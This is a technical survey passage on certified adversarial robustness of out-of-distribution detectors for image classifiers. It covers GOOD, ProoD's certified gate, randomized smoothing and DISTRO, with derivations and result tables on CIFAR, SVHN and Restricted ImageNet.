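The undecided share shrinks from about 21% for GOOD20 to 0.5% for GOOD100, because training on the bound makes it tighter, as Gowal and colleagues had found for classifiers. A more precise verification method could therefore add almost nothing to GOOD100's guarantee. The guarantee is limited because the network gives in-distribution and out-of-distribution images similar confidence, not because IBP is loose.

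Bitterwolf and colleagues published results for eight certified shares, from 0% to 100%. Most papers on certified training report one point on the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness, a practice that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) criticise in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Reporting several points is more informative because the ranking of the methods can depend on which point the researchers picked.

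### Comparing a proof with an attack

GOOD80's guaranteed AUC of 42.3% exceeds outlier exposure's 11.0% under attack, so GOOD80 is provably more robust on these images. The same comparison holds for nearly all the OOD sets. It fails on letters, where outlier exposure has an AUC of 50.9% under attack and GOOD100 guarantees only 3.3%.

No such conclusion is possible about ACET. Its adversarial AUC is 74.5%, well above GOOD80's 48.2%. ACET may be much more robust, or the attack may have missed its weak points. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tripled the radius to 0.03, ACET's adversarial AUC fell to 34.5%, slightly below GOOD80's 36.0%. GOOD80's AUC at that radius was guaranteed to be at least 32.6%.

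A later test of the same GOOD80 network shows how much an adversarial AUC can depend on the attack. Meinke and colleagues evaluated the network on classroom photographs and reproduced both the AUC on untouched images (93.3%) and the guaranteed AUC (55.2%). But their attack lowered the AUC only to 83.6%, while the original attack by Bitterwolf and colleagues had lowered it to 66.9%. The newer attack was weaker on this network even though it used more starting points and a gradient-free search, probably because Bitterwolf and colleagues had also tried images that fooled their other networks. Someone who saw only the newer figure would have overestimated the network's robustness by more than 16 points.

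### Why certified outliers cost little accuracy

Classifiers with certified decisions are much less accurate than ordinary ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 for the IBP classifier of Gowal and colleagues at a radius of 2/255, or about 0.008. GOOD80 has 90.1% at the slightly larger radius of 0.01. On SVHN, the IBP classifier has 85.2% at a radius of 0.01, and GOOD100 has 96.3% at 0.03. Certified classifiers have since improved, and Mao and colleagues report 79.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for SABR, a method that passes only a small part of each ball through the network. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still write that certified classifiers generally perform far worse than ordinary ones on unaltered data.

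The difference comes from where the ranges must be narrow. To certify that a photograph shows a cat, IBP must prove that the cat logit exceeds the dog logit for every image in the ball. The network has to respond to the fine details that separate cats from dogs while keeping its ranges narrow around the images that contain those details.

Mao and colleagues show how severely this restricts the weights. In a two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, IBP is exact only if the signs in the combined matrix follow a strict pattern, which leaves at most 19 of the 100 signs free. In small convolutional networks that they trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP training gave a tightness of 0.803, compared with 0.001 for adversarial training, but its accuracy was 63.0% rather than 81.2%.

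GOOD needs narrow ranges only around outliers, where the ideal output is constant. A ReLU network can produce a constant output by switching units off. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the unit relu(x − 2) receives values between −1.6 and −1.4, so its lower and upper output bounds are both 0. When a unit's whole incoming range is negative, any looseness from earlier layers disappears at that unit. The units that respond to cats and dogs can keep their weights as long as they stay off around outliers.

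GOOD's networks seem to have learned something like this. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the MNIST networks had gradients of exactly zero around most OOD images, as happens when every unit in a layer is switched off. The explanation also fits the results on CIFAR-10, where some outliers share features with the familiar images, so the network cannot switch off units for the outliers without affecting the familiar images too.

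Confidence on familiar images can also fall a long way without affecting accuracy, which depends only on which logit is largest. On CIFAR-10 images, average confidence was 95.1% for the ordinary network, 64.1% for GOOD80 and 53.1% for GOOD95, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. The main drawback of GOOD's guarantees is worse detection of unaltered out-of-distribution images. The guarantees also don't cover the label of a familiar image that an attacker has altered, which certified classifiers give up some accuracy to guarantee.

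### Depth, size and unstable training

The 90.1% accuracy is no lower than that of an ordinary network of the same design, but the design itself limits accuracy. A ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, reached 95.0% when Meinke and colleagues trained it normally. GOOD's CIFAR-10 network has only eight layers with weights, because IBP ranges become too loose in deep networks. Certified classifiers have a similar limit. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, and the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Widening the networks continued to help.

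GOOD's network has few layers but takes up 135 MB, more than a ResNet-50. A single fully connected layer, which links 65,536 values to 512 units, accounts for nearly all of this size.

Training is also long and unstable. When Bitterwolf and colleagues added the full outlier loss at once on SVHN or CIFAR-10, it overwhelmed the classification loss, and the network collapsed to equal probabilities for every input and never recovered. They therefore started from a network already trained with CEDA and continued training for 900 epochs, gradually raising the radius over about the first 200 and κ over about the first 300. They chose the settings mainly for stability. Meinke and colleagues report that the training still sometimes fails.

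The same difficulty arises outside GOOD. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes IBP training as sensitive to the schedules for the radius and the weight of the bound, and notes that finding the right schedules for a new dataset can take extensive experiments.

Changing the training outliers affected both GOOD's accuracy and its guarantees. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection because of offensive labels, so Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 on OpenImages with the original code. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 87.4%, but its guaranteed AUC against house numbers was 43.4%, up from 37.5% for the original network in the same evaluation. For GOOD100, the guaranteed AUC fell from 56.3% to 34.9%.

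The retrained GOOD80 also offers no guarantee at a practical threshold. With the threshold set to let through 95% of familiar images, the guaranteed false positive rate was 100% on all four main OOD sets, so no OOD image had a certificate low enough to ensure its rejection. The attacks got only 48.8% of the house-number images past this threshold, so the network may be much safer than its certificates can prove.

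On CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues could only train GOOD networks with an accuracy below 25%, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Their claim that GOOD cannot be trained on this task goes further than their evidence, because they reused the settings and schedules from CIFAR-10, and IBP training is known to need new ones for each dataset. However, the structure of GOOD's loss also makes training harder when there are many classes. The loss depends on M, the largest bound over all ordered pairs of different classes, and the number of pairs grows from 90 with ten classes to 9,900 with a hundred. A single pair with a loose bound is enough to make the loss large. ProoD avoids this problem by certifying one number instead.

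## ProoD: a certified gate in front of an ordinary classifier

GOOD uses a single network both to tell the classes apart and to keep certified ranges narrow around outliers. ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector) uses a separate network for each task. A small certified network estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution, and an ordinary classifier of any design predicts the class. Meinke and colleagues published the method at NeurIPS 2022. It combines the two outputs with the same weighted average as CCU, but uses a trained network in place of CCU's Gaussian densities.

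### The gate and its bound

The weight w(x) is the small network's estimate that x is in-distribution, and it acts as a gate on the classifier's softmax probabilities q_y(x):

p_y(x) = w(x)·q_y(x) + (1 − w(x))·(1/K)

The gate network outputs a single real number g(x), which a logistic function turns into a probability, w(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−g(x))].

No softmax probability exceeds 1, so at every point u of the ball around an OOD input z

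confidence at u ≤ w(u) + (1 − w(u))/K = 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·w(u)

The right-hand side grows with w(u), so its maximum over the ball lies where the gate is widest open. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound ḡ(z) on g over the ball, and the logistic function converts that into an upper bound w̄(z) on the gate. The certificate is

confidence in the ball ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·w̄(z)

With ten classes and a gate value of at most 0.2, confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Raising the limit on the gate value to 0.5 raises the confidence bound to 0.55, and raising it to 0.9 gives a nearly useless bound of 0.91. As with CCU, the classifier can have any architecture, and the certificate holds even if an attacker fully controls the classifier's output.

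The two networks protect against different inputs. Suppose the gate wrongly gives 0.9 to an untouched OOD photograph, but the classifier has trained on outliers and has a confidence of only 0.12. The gate's mistake does no harm, because the final confidence is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.118. If an attacker raises the classifier's confidence on another photograph to 0.99, a gate of at most 0.2 still keeps the final confidence to at most 0.28. The detector fails only when both networks fail on the same input. As with CCU, the mixing never changes the predicted class, so a bad gate cannot reduce accuracy.

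### Training the gate

Meinke and colleagues train the gate first, on its own, because the long schedules of certified training do not suit an ordinary classifier. The loss is

average of log(1 + exp(−g(x))) over in-distribution training data + average of log(1 + exp(ḡ(z))) over training outliers

This is the usual loss for a two-class problem, except that the bound ḡ(z) replaces g(z) for the outliers. An outlier with ḡ(z) = −1.39, which corresponds to a gate of at most 0.2, contributes a term of 0.22 to the outliers' average. The loss deliberately uses a worst-case bound only for outliers. It uses familiar images unperturbed, so it does not protect against an attacker who closes the gate on a familiar image.

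Meinke and colleagues also force every weight in the gate's last layer to be negative, by writing each one as −exp(h_j) and training h_j. The last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, so its values are never negative, and therefore

g(x) = b − (a sum of nonnegative terms) ≤ b

where b is the offset of the last layer. Every feature in that layer can only lower the gate. To certify an outlier, IBP must prove that some of these features stay on throughout the ball, whereas GOOD can obtain narrow ranges by switching units off. At the start of training the constraint makes g too negative, so Meinke and colleagues set b to 3 initially instead of 0.

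A single bound is much easier to train than GOOD's many logit differences. The radius and the weight of the outlier loss must still increase gradually, over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs on CIFAR, but Meinke and colleagues found the training very stable and report that 100 epochs would have been enough. The gate has five layers with weights and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD. Meinke and colleagues also tried ten gate designs with five to eight layers, and the larger ones gave no better guarantees.

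### Training the classifier behind a fixed gate

Meinke and colleagues apply the outlier exposure loss to the final prediction p but update only the classifier, because the gate must stay fixed for its certificates to remain valid. They call this semi-joint training. A simpler alternative would be to put the finished gate in front of a classifier already trained with outlier exposure.

The benefit of semi-joint training depends on the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the task and OpenImages as outliers, the guaranteed AUC on house numbers was 51.8% with separate training and 53.3% with semi-joint training. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), the first version of the same paper, reported a much larger difference with 80 Million Tiny Images, from 33.4% with separate training to 48.8% with semi-joint training. This may be because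 the classifier has little loss left to reduce on an outlier when the gate is already nearly closed there, so it can stay more confident on familiar images that resemble the outlier. Tiny Images contains many such outliers.

Separate training is still useful because it adds a certificate to a deployed classifier without retraining it or changing any of its predictions.

### Shifting the offset

The gate's loss gives equal weight to familiar images and worst-case outliers, as if half of all inputs were attacks. The gate therefore tends to give low values to everything. This helps the guarantees but hurts ordinary detection, because confidence on familiar images also drops. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to the offset b before training the classifier.

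If the gate were perfect, exp(g(x)) would be the odds that x is familiar, and adding the shift Δ to g(x) would multiply those odds by exp(Δ). A shift of 3 therefore amounts to expecting about 20 familiar inputs for every outlier, and a shift of 5 to expecting about 148. In CCU's formula, the same shifts would divide λ by about 20 and 148, respectively.

Two invented pairs of images show the trade-off for ten classes. In the first pair, a familiar image A has g = 1 before the shift and a classifier confidence of 0.95, and an OOD image B has a certified bound of ḡ = −1. In the second, a familiar image C has g = −2 and a classifier confidence of 0.95, while an unperturbed OOD image D has g = 1 and a classifier confidence of 0.30, so the gate wrongly scores D above C.

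| Shift Δ | A, confidence | B, certificate | C, confidence | D, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

Without a shift, the order of A and B is provably safe, but D outranks C because of the gate's mistake. A shift of 3 gets both pairs right. With a shift of 5, the gate is close to 1 for both A and B, and the certificate must allow for a classifier confidence of 1, so the guarantee for that pair is lost.

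The shift also weakens the bound in absolute terms. A gate of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. A shift of 3 raises the odds to about 5 to 1 and the gate to 0.83, so the certified confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85. Certifying 0.28 after the shift would require a gate below about 0.012 before it.

Δ has to be fixed before training, because training would raise it to gain confidence on familiar images until the model was only an ordinary outlier exposure network. Meinke and colleagues trained a classifier for each whole-number Δ from 0 to 6 and compared them on held-out images from the same source as the training outliers. Among the values that detected unperturbed outliers better than outlier exposure did, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If no value had done better, they would have chosen the one that detected unperturbed outliers best. This gave a Δ of 3 for CIFAR-10,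 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine groups of animals.

### Why the gate closes far from the data

The negative weights give ProoD a guarantee in the limit as well. Take any x ≠ 0 and follow βx as β grows. The gate is a ReLU network, so beyond some β the ray stays in one linear region, where the values of the last hidden layer are

h(βx) = β·Ux + d

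for a fixed matrix U and a fixed vector d. These are outputs of a ReLU, so none of them is ever negative. If some entry of Ux were negative, the corresponding value would fall below zero for large β, which is impossible. Every entry of Ux is therefore zero or positive.

Now assume that Ux ≠ 0, so that at least one entry is positive. Writing v for the weights of the last layer, all of them negative,

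g(βx) = β·⟨v, Ux⟩ + ⟨v, d⟩ + b

and ⟨v, Ux⟩ is negative. Hence g tends to −∞, the gate tends to 0, and the bound on confidence tends to 1/K. (An intermediate formula in the published proof lacks a minus sign, but the conclusion follows from the correct one.)

For example, if a single feature grows as 0.02β, with a weight of −0.5 and an offset of 3, then g = 3 − 0.01β. With ten classes, the upper bound on confidence is 0.89 at β = 100, 0.55 at β = 300 and 0.101 at β = 1,000. The classifier behind the gate may still approach a confidence of 1, as the theorem of Hein and colleagues predicts.

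The proof needs an ordinary ReLU in the last hidden layer, because a leaky ReLU can output negative values, and a negative value times a negative weight would open the gate. Like the theorem on overconfidence, the result gives no distance at which confidence becomes low, whereas CCU's guarantee does. Meinke and colleagues note that multiplying the gate by a factor that decays away from the training data would provide a distance fairly easily, but they preferred not to impose one.

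### Searching for directions that stay open

If Ux = 0, every feature in the last hidden layer stays constant along the ray, and the gate settles at a value that need not be small. No proof rules this out, so Meinke and colleagues tested it experimentally. They measured the average confidence of several networks trained on CIFAR-10 while moving outward from CIFAR-100 images along 100 random directions. It tended to 1/K only for ProoD and GOOD.

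Random directions may miss rare exceptions, so they also searched for directions where the gate value g is large. Starting from a random point on a sphere of radius 100, they took 20,000 gradient steps to maximize g, then increased the radius to 1,000 and took another 20,000 steps. They repeated this for 100 directions and followed each one outward. The largest gate value over all 100 eventually fell to 0.

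A similar search in the first version of the paper found directions in which ATOM assigns high confidence to one of its ordinary classes at any distance, although in most directions it comes to classify the input as an outlier with high confidence. Such a search can therefore find exceptions where they exist. It also suits ProoD's structure, because g reaches its highest possible value, b, where every feature in the gate's last hidden layer is zero. A region like that extending to infinity would be the simplest case of Ux = 0, so maximising g leads towards the exceptions. However, a hundred directions are a small sample of a 3,072-dimensional space, and the condition remains an assumption.

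### Results at radius 0.01

The CIFAR experiments used a ResNet-18 classifier, with OpenImages as the training outliers. The Restricted ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50, with the remaining ImageNet categories as the training outliers. All figures below are AUCs in percent.

| Task | OOD images | Outlier exposure, untouched | Gate alone, untouched | Gate alone, guaranteed | ProoD, untouched | ProoD, guaranteed | ProoD, attacked |
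|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3 | 72.6 | 65.6 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.9 | 59.2 | 49.7 | 99.9 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 91.5 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
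| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 99.5 | 29.6 | 26.4 | 98.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 81.5 | 76.8 | 96.9 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 99.8 | 67.4 | 67.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 | 90.7 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

Outlier exposure's AUC under attack was at most 2.7% on each of these sets. ProoD's guarantees are far higher, and they hold for kinds of images that neither network saw in training. The last two columns show that the guarantees are also nearly exact, so a more precise verification method would improve them very little.

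The mixing formula implies that the gate alone always has a guarantee at least as good as ProoD's. A familiar image x has a final confidence of at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·w(x). To exceed the certificate of an outlier z, it must have w(x) > w̄(z), so the gate alone also correctly ranks every pair that ProoD provably ranks correctly. The classifier can improve detection only on unmodified images, where it accounts for nearly all of the detection performance. On unmodified house numbers, the gate's AUC is 72.6%, well below the 93.8% of a classifier trained without outliers.

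On CIFAR-100, most of the loss comes from the mixing. The gate guarantees 58.2% against house numbers, and ProoD only 19.7%. A classifier with 77% accuracy is often unsure about familiar images, while the certificate has to allow for a confidence of 1 on OOD inputs. A shift of 5 then moves most certificates close to the maximum.

Restricted ImageNet gave better guarantees than either CIFAR task, although its images are much larger. Meinke and colleagues believe these were the first worst-case guarantees for OOD detection at high resolution. Cars and aircraft are obviously different from the animals in Restricted ImageNet, but flowers are harder to distinguish because many of the insect photographs contain them.

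The bounds are tight except on uniform noise. With CIFAR-10 as the task, the guaranteed AUC was 35.0%, while the AUC under attack was 94.7%. The certificate is weak because the gate recognises this noise poorly, with an AUC of 53.8% even before an attack. But the attack must also raise the classifier's confidence, which it mostly failed to do. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a better attack would succeed. In the first version of the paper, they call the weakness fairly minor because simple statistics distinguish noise from photographs.

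### ProoD and GOOD

GOOD offers the only comparable certificates, and only for CIFAR-10. With both methods trained on OpenImages, the accuracies and guaranteed AUCs were:

| Network | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Classrooms | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 47.1% | 43.4% | 70.6% | 72.9% |
| GOOD100 | 87.0% | 48.1% | 34.9% | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 46.1% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 38.2% |

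Meinke and colleagues describe ProoD's guarantees as comparable to GOOD's, "if slightly worse". This understates the gap on smooth noise, where ProoD's guarantees are at least 35 points lower, but on house numbers ProoD is clearly ahead. ProoD is also clearly better in accuracy and in ordinary detection. On unperturbed CIFAR-100 images, GOOD80 has an AUC of 76.7%, 13 points below ProoD.

Under attack, GOOD80 had an AUC of 76.8% on house numbers, compared with 54.1% for ProoD. GOOD80's true worst case lies between 43.4% and 76.8%, while ProoD's is at most 54.1%. Someone who cares more about actual robustness than proof might reasonably prefer GOOD80 if they can accept its lower accuracy. On three of the four OOD sets for CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUCs are higher than those of the retrained ACET and ATOM networks under attack, but that retraining seems to have gone wrong.

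### How nearly free

The phrase "(Almost) for Free" in the paper's title refers to accuracy and ordinary detection, and it is a fair description of both. ProoD's accuracy was 94.99% on CIFAR-10, 77.16% on CIFAR-100 and 97.25% on Restricted ImageNet, within 0.2 points of outlier exposure on all three. Over twelve OOD sets for each CIFAR task, the largest loss in AUC on unperturbed images was 1.9 points. The guaranteed AUC on house numbers varied little across five runs on CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images as outliers, averaging 48.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

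This is partly because Δ is chosen so that ordinary detection matches outlier exposure, whatever guarantee results. The tradeoff is easier to see when the rule gives a smaller shift. With Tiny Images as outliers and CIFAR-100 as the task, the rule gave Δ = 1. The guaranteed AUC on house numbers rose to 33.9%, but accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with outlier exposure, and the AUC on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images was 80.5% instead of 83.9%.

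The gate also adds training time. On one graphics card, it took about 16 hours to train for CIFAR, compared with 4 hours and 20 minutes for the classifier. The shorter schedule that Meinke and colleagues consider sufficient would remove most of this added time.

The larger reservation is that the guarantees are weak. Meinke and colleagues wrote in the first version that the guarantees were not yet useful in practice, since most of the guaranteed AUCs were below 50%. The gate is a weak detector even on held-out photographs from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers. The CIFAR-10 gate had an AUC of 64.8% on these, while outlier exposure reached 99.7%.

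ProoD also needs suitable outliers. A reviewer of the GOOD paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues objected in 2020 that the outliers used in training may not represent the OOD inputs a system later receives. A certificate is valid whatever the outliers were, but it is low only if what the gate learned from them carries over to the new input. On unperturbed smooth noise, the CIFAR-100 gate had an AUC of 67.2% after training with Tiny Images but 29.6% after training with OpenImages. The gate trained with OpenImages gave smooth noise higher in-distribution scores than it gave most CIFAR-100 images.

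The classifier also depends on which outliers it is trained with. For CIFAR-10 against unmodified CIFAR-100 images, ProoD's AUC was 96.0% with Tiny Images and 89.8% with OpenImages. An ordinary network trained without outliers had 90.0%, so training with OpenImages did not improve detection on this pair.

### No guarantee at a working threshold

At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, ProoD handles unperturbed OOD images well. On the CIFAR-10 task, it wrongly accepts 9.1% of house-number images, compared with 15.4% for outlier exposure. But the proven upper bound on its false positive rate under adversarial perturbation is at least 99.9% for every task and every main OOD set.

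A loose bound does not explain this, because the attacks got at least 98.7% of the images through. An OOD image is guaranteed to be rejected only if its certificate lies below the confidence of 95% of familiar images. On house numbers, the certificate lies on average below the confidence of only 53.3% of familiar images, which is the guaranteed AUC, and hardly any image comes near 95%.

Meinke and colleagues write that useful bounds on this rate are beyond all current methods, but their appendix contains some modest exceptions. The released GOOD100 network has a guaranteed rate of 85.7% on CIFAR-100 images, so it provably rejects one in seven. The gate for Restricted ImageNet, used alone, has a guaranteed rate of 63.7% on cars, so it provably rejects more than a third. Neither is a practical detector, since GOOD100 accepts 78.7% of the untouched CIFAR-100 images and the gate accepts 51.7%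 of the untouched cars. But these results show that the mixing and the shift remove a guarantee that the gate has on its own.

### A larger radius

Meinke and colleagues trained the gates at a radius of 0.01 and then computed certificates for the same networks at 8/255. The guaranteed AUCs were:

| Task | OOD images | Gate alone, 0.01 | Gate alone, 8/255 | ProoD, 0.01 | ProoD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
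| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 44.1% | 46.1% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 65.6% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 58.2% | 50.5% | 19.7% | 16.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 76.8% | 60.4% | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 86.9% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

The small losses are surprising because IBP ranges widen with the radius and the gates were not trained for this radius. The bounds also remain fairly tight. On house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the task, the attack reduced ProoD's AUC to 50.8%, about four points above the guarantee.

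### A robust classifier behind the gate

Because the gate works with any classifier, Meinke and colleagues also placed the CIFAR-10 gate in front of the adversarially trained classifier whose confidence they had attacked on images of house numbers. This classifier is 58.5% accurate when an attacker alters the familiar images by up to 8/255, and adding the gate does not change this accuracy.

At a radius of 0.01, the AUC on attacked house numbers rose only from 84.0% to 84.5%, and the changes on the other three sets were similarly small. The guaranteed AUC on house numbers rose from 0 to 17.9%, far below the 53.3% that the same gate gives with its own classifier. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to be less confident on familiar images, so fewer of those images have confidence above the certificates.

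The certificate also ignores any robustness of the classifier, because it assumes that an attacker can always raise the classifier's confidence to 1. If one could prove that this confidence stays below some value c in the ball, with c at least 1/K, the bound would become w̄·c + (1 − w̄)/K. With ten classes, a gate value of at most 0.9 and c = 0.5, the bound would be 0.46 instead of 0.91. Such a proof would need a way to certify a deep classifier that was not trained for IBP.

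## Certifying detectors that were not trained for it

GOOD and ProoD depend on networks trained to have tight interval bounds, whereas randomised smoothing needs no bounds on the network. It scores many noisy copies of an input and takes the mean or median score, and the noise limits how fast that value can change as the input changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first tight guarantee for classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise. The method works with networks of any architecture and size, and an earlier version had produced the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet.

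### How noise limits the score

Let h(x) be a detection score between 0 and 1, such as the confidence. The smoothed score is

H(x) = average of h(x + δ) over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ in every pixel value

An attacker who moves x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so their averages cannot differ much. The worst case is a score that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, with the attacker heading straight for the boundary. If a share p of the copies started on the high side, the boundary lay −Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The attack brings it r/σ closer. Hence

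H(x') ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(H(x)) + r/σ) for every x' within distance r of x

Median smoothing takes the median of the noisy scores instead of the mean. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), which certifies measures of image quality, notes that the mean is more sensitive to outliers. The median also suits scores without an upper limit, such as distances. To certify an upper bound on the median, let t be the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the scores of noisy copies of x. At most a share Φ(−r/σ) of the scores lies above t, and moving x by r can raise that share to at most Φ(0) = 1/2. The median therefore stays at or below t throughout the ball of radius r around x.

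Take an OOD photograph of CIFAR size with a smoothed confidence of 0.30, and noise with σ = 0.12:

| l2 radius r | Bound on smoothed confidence | Percentile that bounds the median | Largest l-infinity ball inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.49 | 69th | 0.0011 |
| 0.12 | 0.68 | 84th | 0.0022 |
| 0.24 | 0.93 | 98th | 0.0043 |
| 0.55 | above 0.999 | above the 99.9th | 0.01 |

In the second row, Φ⁻¹(0.30) is −0.52, adding r/σ = 1 gives 0.48, and Φ(0.48) is 0.68.

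The last column converts between the two kinds of ball. An l2 radius of 0.12 allows a change of 0.12 in a single pixel value, or of 0.12/√3072 = 0.0022 in all 3,072 of them. An l-infinity radius of 0.01 allows a change of 0.01 in every value, for an l2 distance of 0.55, but not a change of 0.12 in one value, so neither ball contains the other. To cover the l-infinity ball that GOOD and ProoD certify, smoothing must certify an l2 radius of 0.55, where the bound in this example is useless. With σ = 0.5 the bound at that radius would be 0.72, but only if the smoothed confidence stayed at 0.30 under so much noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only l2 balls, and describes other noise distributions for other shapes.

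The certificate covers only H, so the original network h may still be highly confident somewhere in the ball, and a system has to run the smoothed detector on every input. Nobody can compute H exactly for a real network, so it has to be estimated from noisy copies of the input, which adds sampling error. With 10,000 copies and an error probability of 0.1%, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average at most 0.019 above the sample average, which raises the bound from 0.68 to 0.70. Each copy also requires a separate pass through the network. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls smoothing the strongest certification method available and names the time it takes as its main weakness.

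### Certifying the decision of Dirichlet models

Smoothing can also certify the decision to accept or reject an input. If a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies leads to the same decision, the majority decision cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) of the input. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, that distance is about 0.13. The standard algorithm, described in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), replaces p with a lower confidence bound and abstains if the bound is not above 1/2.

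*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier et al., 2020) applied this to Dirichlet-based models, which output a positive number α_k for each class instead of a probability. The predicted probability is α_k divided by the sum of all the α's, and the sum acts as a count of the evidence. Outputs of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class probability 1/3, but only the second indicates much evidence. The detection score was the differential entropy of the resulting Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, which is high when there is little evidence.

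These scores are as easy to attack as softmax confidence. For models trained on CIFAR-10, an attack on images of house numbers with an l2 radius of 0.5 reduced the area under the precision-recall curve (a different measure from the AUC) from 82.8% to 20.8% for DDNet, which condenses an ensemble into one network. For PostNet, which fits densities to the training data, the area fell from 81.8% to 23.3%.

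For the certificates, Kopetzki and colleagues set a threshold for each model and counted the images that the model provably classified correctly as familiar or OOD. Of the four models, only PriorNet was trained with outliers. EvNet is the evidential method that had failed against Meinke and Hein's attack around noise.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accepted, σ = 0.1 | House numbers rejected, σ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 accepted, σ = 0.5 | House numbers rejected, σ = 0.5 |
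|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2% | 3.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| PostNet | 23.6% | 99.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| DDNet | 63.7% | 27.9% | 53.0% | 77.6% |
| EvNet | 53.2% | 54.9% | 13.1% | 94.3% |

At σ = 0.5, PostNet provably rejects every house number (mean radius 1.37) and every CIFAR-10 image (mean radius 1.30). The certificates are valid, but they prove only that the decision is stable, and a detector that rejects everything is perfectly stable. Adding the shares of correct decisions on the two datasets gives 100% for such a detector and only 108% for EvNet at σ = 0.1.

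The researchers chose the thresholds to maximise accuracy on validation data. If they did this without noise, adding noise may have pushed almost all the scores to one side of the threshold. Training on noisy images helped three of the four models, which supports this explanation. At σ = 0.5, EvNet then certified 63.9% of the CIFAR-10 images and 85.6% of the house numbers, with mean radii of 0.98 and 0.81. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.81 is more than enough to contain an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01. That is a good result, but the network was trained for smoothing. PriorNet did not benefit in the same way, and at σ = 0.1 it certified 97.5% of the house numbers but 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 images.

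### DISTRO: a denoiser behind the gate

A network that was not trained on noisy images often misclassifies them, but a denoiser can remove the noise first. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISTRO, a detector that adds Gaussian noise to the input, removes it with a single step of a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images), and passes the result to ProoD's classifier. With more steps, the diffusion model could replace details of the image with generated ones. ProoD's gate still receives the original input, and the final confidence is the same weighted average with the uniform distribution as in ProoD.

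The results below are averages over eight OOD sets, with attacks and gate certificates at an l-infinity radius of 0.01:

| Task | Detector | Accuracy | AUC, untouched | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 95.5% | 98.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 95.5% | 98.7% | 59.5% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 76.8% | 90.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 76.8% | 90.9% | 37.5% | 62.8% |

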